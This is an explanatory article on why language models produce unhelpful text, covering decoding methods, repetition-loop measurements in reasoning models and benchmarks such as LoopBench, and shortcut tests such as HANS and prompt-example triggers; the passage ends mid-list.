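# Shortcut learning and repetitive decoding as causes of unhelpful text from language models

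## How a language model writes text, and what shortcuts and repetition loops are

A language model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Some of what they write is useless, such as a sentence that repeats until the length limit or a fluent answer to a question the user didn't ask. Researchers have closely studied two mechanisms behind such text. One is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a superficial rule that works on its training data but doesn't capture the intended task. The other is degeneration, in which generated text becomes dull, incoherent or endlessly repetitive.

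### Predicting and generating

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far (the context), it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the probabilities include 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

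Decoding is the procedure that chooses a token from the model's distribution. The chosen token is added to the end of the context, the model computes a new distribution for the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, if "all" is chosen, the next distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77. After a few hundred cycles, much of the context may be the model's own output. No step in the cycle checks whether a finished paragraph makes sense or repeats the one before it.

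Training runs differently. The model works through existing text, and at each position it predicts the next token from the true preceding tokens. An optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the true token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A true token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Minimising the sum makes the training text as probable as possible, hence the name maximum-likelihood training. The other common name is teacher forcing, because the model always continues from the correct text, whatever it would have written itself. Slides for the University of Washington's *Natural Language Generation* lecture treat the two names as synonyms.

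When a model generates text, it continues from its own earlier output instead of from correct text. Sebastian Raschka points out in a guide to debugging repetition loops that one weak choice can move the model into a context that rarely appeared in training, where its predictions may be worse. The usual term for this mismatch between training and generation is exposure bias.

### Decoding methods

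Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only five tokens and has read "The soup was". The numbers below are invented, and a column may not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| too | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
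| green | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "good". It involves no chance, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) observed in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that this doesn't match the training loss, which depends on the probability of the true token, while greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks top. If the true token was "cold", raising its probability from 0.30 to 0.39 cuts the loss from 1.20 to 0.94, but the greedy output does not change as long as "good" stays at 0.40.

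Beam search looks for a probable sequence instead of a probable next token. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every possible token, and keeps the highest-scoring results. With a beam of two, it keeps both "good" and "cold" after the first step. Suppose the most likely token after "good" is "and", at 0.35, and the most likely after "cold" is a full stop, at 0.60. Then "good and" scores 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 and "cold." scores 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, so beam search ranks "cold." higher, though greedy decoding ruled it out at the first word.

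The remaining methods sample, which means they draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Plain sampling from this distribution picks "Tuesday" one time in twenty. If 5% of the probability is on nonsense at every step, a 200-token passage will contain about ten nonsensical tokens, and each of them becomes context for what follows.

Temperature is a number $T$ that adjusts the distribution before the decoder draws a token. The decoder divides the model's raw scores by $T$ before converting them into probabilities, which is the same as raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of "Tuesday" to about 1%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 11%. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so in practice temperature 0 means greedy decoding.

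Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. With $p$ = 0.8, "good" and "cold" total only 0.70, so top-p also keeps "too", which raises the total to 0.85. The size of the set therefore varies with the distribution. If the model had put 0.90 on "good", top-p would have kept only that token, while top-k with $k$ = 2 would still have kept a second one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) made this argument for top-p when it introduced the method and compared it with older decoders.

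Deployed systems combine these settings, and some use very light truncation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the top-p threshold for its Claude models as typically 0.99 or 0.999. Such a threshold would exclude nothing in the soup example, but it removes many very unlikely tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Many decoders also offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens or sequences that have already appeared.

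### What counts as a shortcut

Decoding uses the distribution a model has learned, and shortcuts arise during that learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. A decision rule is the relation between input and output that the network implements.

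The definition of a shortcut depends on two kinds of test. Researchers usually split one pool of examples at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The test set is then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with respect to the training set, and any coincidence in the pool appears in both parts. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test differs systematically from the training data. A rule overfits if it fits the training examples but fails the i.i.d. test. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails the o.o.d. test, while the intended solution passes both.

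Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned location rather than shape. Three of the same researchers add in *Shortcuts*, published in The Gradient, that both location and shape solve the training set, so there was no reason to expect the network to learn shape rather than location. Why training so often produces the easier rule is a question for theory.

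One example from text concerns BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. BERT appeared to be able to find the correct line of argument in a dataset of natural-language arguments. But the word "not" appeared with the correct answer often enough that a model could beat chance just by detecting it. When researchers removed such cues from the dataset, BERT's performance dropped to chance.

The definition suits classification, where each input has a right answer. The intended rule is harder to state for open-ended text, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that even with stars and moons, the intended solution depends on who is judging. One silly reply from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. A better test is to change the suspected cue while keeping the task the same, and see whether performance falls.

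### Degeneration and how to measure it

Holtzman and colleagues use "degeneration" for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops. The loops are the easiest part to count. Most measures start from n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, and Welleck and colleagues compute the share of them that are duplicates within one continuation:

$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

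With $n$ = 4, the phrase "we are going to crash" contains two 4-grams, both distinct, so its score is 0. Written twice, it contains seven 4-grams, five of them distinct, and the score is 0.29. Written twenty times, it contains 97 4-grams, still only five of them distinct, and the score is 0.95.

This measure cannot detect a model that gives everyone the same short answer. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, count the distinct n-grams across a whole set of replies and divide by the total number of words generated, which gives distinct-1 for single words and distinct-2 for word pairs. If a model replies "I don't know" a thousand times, each reply scores 0 on seq-rep-n because it repeats nothing internally, but the set has a distinct-1 of 3/3,000, or 0.001. A high distinct-n does not prove that the replies are good.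 In Li and colleagues' test on Twitter conversations, an older phrase-based system had a distinct-1 of 0.098 against 0.023 for the neural baseline, but its replies overlapped less with human ones (a BLEU score of 3.60 against 4.31).

A loop detector turns repetition into a yes-or-no verdict by setting a threshold, and the loop rate is the share of outputs that cross it. The thresholds in use are far apart:

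- Holtzman and colleagues count a loop when a phrase of at least two tokens occurs three or more times in a row at the end of the output.
- Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, require some 30-gram to appear at least 20 times anywhere in the response.
- *LoopGuard* (2026) sets limits of 0.2 on the type–token ratio (distinct tokens divided by all tokens) and 0.12 on the compression ratio, which reflects how far lossless compression shrinks the text. It also requires the repetition to persist.

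A five-token sentence that repeats at the end of an output meets Holtzman and colleagues' criterion after three copies, but it needs 25 copies to meet Pipis and colleagues' criterion, even when overlapping 30-grams are counted. An output that loops for a page and then recovers meets only the Pipis criterion. Loop rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the detectors match. *LoopGuard* reports that moderate changes to its thresholds make little difference, but this result covers only its own benchmarks.

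Exact matching can also miss loops that vary slightly. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a numbered list that repeated the same phrase on every line while the line number and the last word changed. A detector for exactly periodic runs of tokens missed the loop, and only a separate check for repeated phrases caught it.

### Four kinds of unhelpful text

The measures above cover only some kinds of bad output, so it is useful to sort bad output by the problem it causes for the reader.

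Repeated text includes verbatim loops, in which the same words recur, and semantic loops, in which the same point recurs in different words. One output can contain both. Pipis and colleagues gave a competition mathematics problem about pairing letters into two-letter words to a small reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. The model first kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a sorted pair, and later repeated a single sentence stating that fact. Counts of repeated word sequences (n-grams) reliably detect only the verbatim loop.

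Generic text would fit almost any prompt. Li and colleagues trained a conversation model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles, and its top-ranked reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know". Distinct-n can detect this if it is computed over enough replies.

Off-topic text begins on the subject of the prompt and then moves away from it, which can happen without any repeated words. Holtzman and colleagues prompted a model with a sentence about young whales stranded on the Australian coast, and under top-p sampling the continuation drifted into writing about birds.

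A language model can also write fluent text that answers a different question. In Li and colleagues' model, the second-ranked reply to "How old are you?" was "I'm fine", which answers "How are you?" and ranked well above "Twenty-five". A shortcut based on the words the two questions share would produce this error, but Li and colleagues did not test for one, and "I'm fine" is generic enough to rank high for that reason alone. N-gram statistics can't detect this kind of error, so someone has to read the question and answer together.

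### Where a bad output comes from

A bad output can come from what the model learned, from how the decoder used it, or from a serving fault, which is an error in the software or hardware that runs the model. The text alone rarely shows which. For instance, a loop under greedy decoding usually requires both a model that ranks the repetition first and a decoder that always picks the top-ranked option. Separating the causes requires changing one at a time while holding the others fixed.

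Pipis and colleagues compared OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model distilled from (trained on the outputs of) a larger one, with its teacher, QwQ-32B. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. Both used the same decoder, so the difference must come from what the models had learned. For the letter-pairing problem, they also took the student's text just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it greedily. The teacher made progress. This was only one trace, but the comparison changed nothing except the model. They then kept the models fixed and varied the temperature. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, which shows that decoding matters too, but the student's responses were still much longer than the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature is a stopgap that doesn't correct the errors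 in learning.

Serving faults can be mistaken for either of the other sources. In August 2025, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, and some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. A reader might well have blamed a temperature setting that was too high. A separate compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. Neither fault changed the models' parameters, and Anthropic's routine evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting.

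Raschka's guide also describes simpler bugs that can cause loops. The code may keep feeding the model the original prompt without adding the token it just generated. The prompt may also lack the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, in which case the model may write both sides of the conversation indefinitely. Raschka would check the template and the generation code before changing the sampling settings. If greedy decoding still repeats after those checks but moderate sampling usually doesn't, the decoding is probably part of the problem. If every method repeats on many prompts, he would look more closely at the model, its training data or the template.

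## Measurements: how often generated text is dull or repeats itself

Researchers measured dull text before they measured loops. The standard early example is Li and colleagues' work on conversation models. Their distinct-1 scores show that the neural baseline's replies were less varied than those of the older phrase-based system, but don't measure the share of generic replies. The scores also fall as samples get longer, because a longer sample contains fewer new words per thousand, so distinct-n can only compare sets of similar length.

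Beam search can miss the output to which a translation model gives the highest probability. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne (2019) wrote a search procedure that always finds this output and ran it with a standard English–German model on a whole test set from WMT, an annual translation competition. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was empty, meaning the model ended the translation before writing a word. Even with a beam of 100, beam search missed the most probable output in most cases, which is partly why such systems returned real translations.

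Multiplying probabilities favours short outputs. In an invented example, if every token in a 20-token translation has probability 0.8, the whole translation has probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. If the end token has probability 0.02 at the first step, the empty translation is more probable. Stahlberg and Byrne traced their result to a bias of this kind. Holtzman and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With a beam of 64 or more, the top-ranked continuation was to stop immediately after the prompt.

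### GPT-2 compared with human writing

In their main experiment, Holtzman and colleagues used the same detector to look for loops in machine and human text. They gave GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents outside its training set. The model wrote 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens with each decoding method. The researchers counted the passages that ended in at least three consecutive copies of a phrase.

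They also computed perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues argue that good machine text should have about the same perplexity as human text, not the lowest possible.

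| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, beam of 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

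Greedy decoding looped in almost three out of four passages, compared with about 14 in 5,000 for human text. Beam search looped less often than greedy decoding, but widening the beam reduced repetition largely because the outputs became shorter. Adding a temperature of 0.7 to top-k sampling, a common combination at the time, raised the loop rate from 0.78% to 8.86%.

Text that rarely loops can still be poor. Plain sampling looped slightly less often than human writers did, but the perplexity of its text was almost twice that of human text, and many of its passages made little sense. To check quality directly, Holtzman and colleagues collected 20 ratings of how typical each passage seemed, for 200 passages per method. They combined the ratings with the model's probabilities into a score called HUSE, which is higher when machine text is harder for a classifier to tell from human text. Top-p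 scored 0.97, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94 and plain sampling scored 0.67. The top-p and top-k scores are for slightly altered decoders, with a tenth of the original distribution mixed back in, because truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, which sharply lowers HUSE.

Human text has a much lower average probability per token than the text that beam search finds. Holtzman and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that beam search loops because it misses better sentences with even higher probabilities. A more thorough search for probable text would move further from human writing.

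### How repetition raises its own probability

Repetition in the training text doesn't explain these loop rates. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning to Break the Loop* that consecutive repeated sentences make up only 0.02% of Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on this collection and measured how the probability of a sentence changes each time it recurs.

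Take the sentence "I love oranges." The model gives "oranges" some probability after "I love". If the context is "I love oranges. I love", the model has already seen the word once after the same opening, and its probability may be different. Xu and colleagues extended this comparison to 100 repetitions. They pasted copies of a sentence one after another, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. From these records they computed three averages for each repetition:

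- the mean probability of the tokens
- the share of tokens with a higher probability than in the first copy
- the share of tokens that had both risen in probability and reached the top rank, so that greedy decoding would choose them.

The test covered 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens in each set had become more probable. The average probability in each set kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. This effect, called self-reinforcement, appeared even for the random strings, so it doesn't require a sentence that makes sense or resembles the training text.

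The effect was stronger for sentences that were initially more probable. When Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also reached higher levels. Greedy decoding selects the most probable token at every step, so it tends to write sentences that reinforce themselves most.

Xu and colleagues built the repetitions by hand because the model doesn't always enter a loop when it writes freely, and when it does, the copies often differ by a word or a stray symbol. Hand-built contexts only show what happens once repetition has begun, so the researchers had to let the model write to measure how often loops occur. They gave it 50 tokens of an article, and it produced the next 100 under greedy decoding. On average, 44.2% of the 4-grams in a continuation were duplicates, compared with 1.1% in the human text. For whole sentences,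 the figures were 14.5% and 0.01%. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, duplicate 4-grams fell to 1.4%, and duplicate sentences were about as rare as in human writing.

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the model has learned a shortcut, which is to copy whatever followed the same words earlier. The curves fit this explanation, but the team did not look for a copying rule inside the network. Holtzman and colleagues had already found that repeating a phrase raised its probability in GPT-2, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, so the effect isn't limited to one model trained on Wikipedia.

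### Reasoning models on competition mathematics

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues suggest this is partly because the long chains of thought used to train these models contain a lot of backtracking and restating.

Researchers tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. Answers could run to about 30,000 tokens, and they used no repetition penalty. An answer counted as a loop if the same 30-gram appeared in it at least 20 times.

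All nine models looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. At temperature 0, larger models looped less often than smaller ones in the same family. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models, trained to imitate the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, looped in 76% of answers at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, looped in 54%. In the OpenThinker3 family, the rate was 30% at 1.5 billion parameters, 10% at 7 billion and 4% for QwQ-32B, the model they were trained to imitate. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43%, and a version with additional reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

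Greedy answers to the same problem differ only through small irregularities in the computation, so the 20 answers to each problem are not independent observations. In one check, QwQ-32B continued the same text greedily five times and produced only two different versions. The reliability of the rates at temperature 0 therefore depends more on the number of problems (60) than on the number of answers (1,200). QwQ-32B's 4% rate is about 48 answers, which could all come from three problems.

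Most models looped more often on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems in each exam paper by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared loop rates at temperature 0 on the five easiest and the five hardest. Using a different temperature to define difficulty matters because a model that loops on a problem will usually also fail it. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones. The two Phi-4 models looped more often on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated a line such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". Because they reached an answer more often on easy problems, they had more chances to loop in this way.

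When Pipis and colleagues loosened their detector to require only a 10-gram that appears 10 times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser criterion had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. The looser criterion also ranked OpenThinker3-1.5B (84%) above the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student of DeepSeek-R1 (74%), whereas the strict one had ranked it well below (30% against 49%). Tightening the detector had less effect. Requiring 60 copies instead of 20 changed most rates by a few points, and the largest drop was from 37% to 22%.

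The findings on model size and on student and teacher models also held on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Ordinary instruction-tuned models looped less than their reasoning counterparts, though a few still looped noticeably.

### LoopBench

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, looked for tasks that make models loop and built a benchmark, LoopBench, from them. It has 700 items, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for approximating roots. The other four involve many dependent steps: the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, puzzles in which people deduce hidden numbers, and finding a path through a grid with obstacles. GPT-5 generated the items. A standard instruction tells the model to write out every step.

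Duan and colleagues count two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a unit of one or more digits repeats for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, the same sentence or group of sentences repeats more than a set number of times. They ran the open models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0 with a mild repetition penalty, and the commercial models at their default settings.

At temperature 0.6, the total loop rates of the open reasoning models were 15% to 62%. Models without reasoning training had total rates of 16% to 25%, and nearly all of their loops were numerical. Their statement-loop rates stayed below 3%, while one reasoning model's rate reached 45%. Statement loops are therefore largely a problem of reasoning models, which agrees with what Pipis and colleagues saw on AIME, while numerical loops affect every type of model.

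The commercial models, which date from 2025, looped less often, but not negligibly. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the items with its reasoning mode on and 6.7% with it off, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3% and 7.4%. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus looped on 15% to 17%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash on 23% with reasoning on. DeepSeek's reasoning service looped on 12% and its chat service on 8%. Almost all of these were numerical loops. Statement loops occurred on at most 1.2% of the items, except with DeepSeek's reasoning service (1.3%) and MiMo-V2-Flash (4.9% with reasoning on and 1.4% with it off).

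Some of the sample items that Duan and colleagues publish make these rates hard to interpret. One asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a model that follows the instructions will write 700 zeros. If the model's tokeniser gives each digit its own token, the detector will count this correct answer as a numerical loop. Duan and colleagues chose the 500-token threshold because no item was supposed to need more than 500 digits, but this one needs more than 700.

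A path-finding sample has no solution. It asks for a route through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9) and blocks every point, except those two, whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Each move changes one coordinate by 1, so it changes the sum by 1. To get from a sum of 0 to a sum of 36, the route must pass through a point with a sum of 3, and all of those are blocked. The right response is to say that no route exists. A model that keeps searching has still failed, but its failure is weak evidence of how it handles solvable problems. Two samples are too few to show how many of the 700 items have similar faults.

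### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. But Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and either size or distillation, and conclude that looping comes from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity. Both studies tested six of the same reasoning models, so comparing those models' looping rates can show how much the test conditions alone change them.

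| Model | AIME 2024–25, temperature 0 (Pipis and colleagues) | AIME 2025, temperature 0.1 (Duan and colleagues) | LoopBench, temperature 0.1 (Duan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Qwen 7B | 49% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Qwen 32B | 37% | 10% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Llama 8B | 54% | 17% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 0% | 46% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 10% | 53% |
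| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 17% | 48% |

On AIME, Duan and colleagues' looping rates are less than half of Pipis and colleagues' for all six models. Duan and colleagues' repetition penalty probably accounts for some of the gap, but the two studies also used different detectors, slightly different temperatures and different truncation settings, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The AIME 2025 column is also coarse, because with 30 problems each loop adds 3.3 percentage points. Changing the task had a larger effect than any of these differences. QwQ-32B barely loops on AIME, but it looped on almost half of LoopBench.

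The disagreement about size becomes much smaller when numerical and statement loops are kept apart. Duan and colleagues' tables cover two families at three sizes each:

| Model | Statement loops at temperature 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 | Numerical loops at temperature 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Qwen 7B | 61% / 45% / 3.9% | 31% / 17% / 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Qwen 14B | 45% / 37% / 2.1% | 30% / 19% / 13% |
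| DeepSeek-R1 student, Qwen 32B | 45% / 36% / 2.2% | 21% / 14% / 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% / 10% / 2.1% | 25% / 19% / 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% / 5% / 1.3% | 30% / 22% / 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8% / 4% / 0.9% | 33% / 26% / 18% |

The largest model in each family has fewer statement loops than the smallest at every temperature. Numerical loops fall with size among the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but rise with size in Qwen3, where adding the two kinds of loop together hides the fall in statement loops. AIME problems rarely call for hundreds of digits, so Pipis and colleagues were probably measuring something much closer to statement loops, and the two studies agree on those. Numerical loops may rise with size in Qwen3 because larger models are more likely to write out a long expansion in full, which would give the detector more to find, but nobody has tested this.

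Even for statement loops, size matters less than training. At 32 billion parameters and a temperature of 0.6, the student of DeepSeek-R1 had a statement-loop rate of 36%, compared with 4% for Qwen3-32B. Distillation doesn't always make looping worse. A newer student of DeepSeek-R1, built on Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base, looped on 15% of LoopBench at that temperature, while Qwen3-8B looped on 29%. This is consistent with Pipis and colleagues, who compared students with their much larger teacher rather than with other models of the same size.

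Statement loops nearly vanish at temperature 1.0 in most models, but numerical loops often persist. For Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rose from 20% at temperature 0.1 to 39% at 1.0. Duan and colleagues changed the top-k and top-p settings along with the temperature, so temperature may not explain the whole difference.

### From a stress test to ordinary use

LoopBench rates can't be used to estimate how often people encounter loops, because Duan and colleagues chose tasks that tend to cause them. In their own comparison, at temperature 0.6, the 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of LoopBench but on 7.5% of 200 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines. Claude Opus 4.1 did not loop on any of the SuperGPQA questions.

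Finding no loops in 200 answers does not rule out a fairly high rate. If a model looped on 1.5% of such questions, a sample of 200 would still contain no loops about one time in twenty. A service that answers millions of requests a day could produce thousands of loops at a rate too low to show up reliably in a test of this size.

The settings also differ from ordinary use. Pipis and colleagues note that most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping, so their rates at temperature 0 don't reflect recommended use. Duan and colleagues tested commercial models at the default settings, which are closer to normal conditions. But their prompts included requests that few users make, such as asking for 500 decimal places or forbidding the model to skip a step.

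An estimate for ordinary use would need the loop rate for each type of request and the share of requests that belong to that type:

$$\text{overall loop rate} = \sum_i (\text{share of requests of type } i) \times (\text{loop rate on type } i)$$

Pipis et al. and Duan et al. measured loop rates for a few demanding types of request but not how common those types are, so their loop rates don't show how often users see loops overall. Suppose the model loops on 4.7% of requests that resemble LoopBench items and never on anything else. Users would see 47 loops per million requests if one request in 1,000 were of that type, and 470 if one in 100 were.

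## Tests: what happens when a shortcut stops working

Researchers test for a shortcut by finding a cue that usually appears with the right answer, then writing inputs in which it appears with a wrong one. If a model relies on the cue, its score should fall, sometimes below chance.

The score may also fall because the new inputs are harder or stranger than the old ones, so a good test needs a control. For instance, researchers can give people the same test, or give the model equally strange inputs in which the cue can't mislead it.

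### Word overlap and HANS

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI, a large dataset for this task, only checked whether the hypothesis reused words from the premise. They counted 2,158 examples in MNLI's training set that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the contradicting examples have a negation in the premise only, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could keep the first shortcut and handle those examples with a second one about negation.

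The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", meaning that the hypothesis follows from it. Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge". Every word of the hypothesis still appears in the premise, but the hypothesis no longer follows. A model that only checks for shared words will answer "entailment" both times.

McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 items of this kind, a collection they called HANS. It covers three versions of the rule. In the first, a premise implies any hypothesis made of its words. In the subsequence version, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly imply that the actor danced. In the constituent version, a premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly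 imply that the artist slept. The hypothesis does follow from the premise in half of the items for each version.

BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its HANS scores were very different:

| Version of the rule | Accuracy when the hypothesis follows | Accuracy when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT gave the same answer almost every time. This is visible only in the six separate scores, because their average, 55%, is close to what guessing would produce. On passive sentences like the one about the actor and the judge, BERT got every item wrong when the hypothesis didn't follow.

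HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of it, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers scored about the same whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or didn't (77%), whereas nearly all of BERT's mistakes were in one of these two categories, which difficulty alone would not explain.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT after adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% in all six categories, so it was able to make the distinction, but training on MNLI alone had not taught it to. It didn't always generalize to sentence types missing from the added examples. When they left out items that swap subject and object, BERT still got those right. But when they left out passive premises that imply the hypothesis and kept those that don't, BERT scored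 0% on the missing type. It had probably replaced one shortcut with another, rejecting any hypothesis that came with a passive premise.

### Shortcuts taken from examples in the prompt

BERT learned its shortcut during training, as its parameters changed. Larger language models can also learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters (in-context learning). In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in such examples.

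Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the prompt contains four labelled reviews. The researchers add "This is a shortcut." to the end of the positive ones. They then add the same sentence to negative reviews and ask the model to label them. If the model has linked the sentence to the positive label, it will mislabel these reviews as positive.

OPT-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, fell from 96% to 62% accuracy on one set of film reviews. On another set, a single common word lowered GPT-2 Large's accuracy from 63% to 22%.

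Two controls suggest that odd wording in the test reviews didn't cause the large drops in score. When the trigger was only in the prompt's examples, all but one of the reported scores moved by less than 5 points, and the exception rose by 6.4. When the trigger was only in the test reviews, scores changed by less than 4 points. The large drops occurred only when the trigger was in both, even though the test reviews were worded just as oddly when the examples didn't contain it.

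Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts, but the evidence is mixed. With the added sentence, the drop on the first set of film reviews grew from 22 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model to 34 for the 13-billion one. But on product reviews, the largest OPT model had the smallest drop, at 35 points, compared with 49 to 59 for the three smaller ones. The smallest GPT-2 model scored about 50% even without a trigger, so we can't infer much about its robustness from its small drops on film reviews.

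Writing the examples for one label in Shakespearean or biblical English, a less conspicuous cue than a sentence that calls itself a shortcut, also lowered accuracy noticeably. In a prompt with eight examples, one example with the trigger was enough to lower accuracy. Someone who pastes a few examples into a prompt could easily create such a cue by accident, for instance by taking all the positive ones from the same website.

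### Six shortcuts in chat models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight chat models on six kinds of shortcut. Three came from HANS. For the others, the researchers altered 3,000 MNLI items:

- For negation, they added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis.
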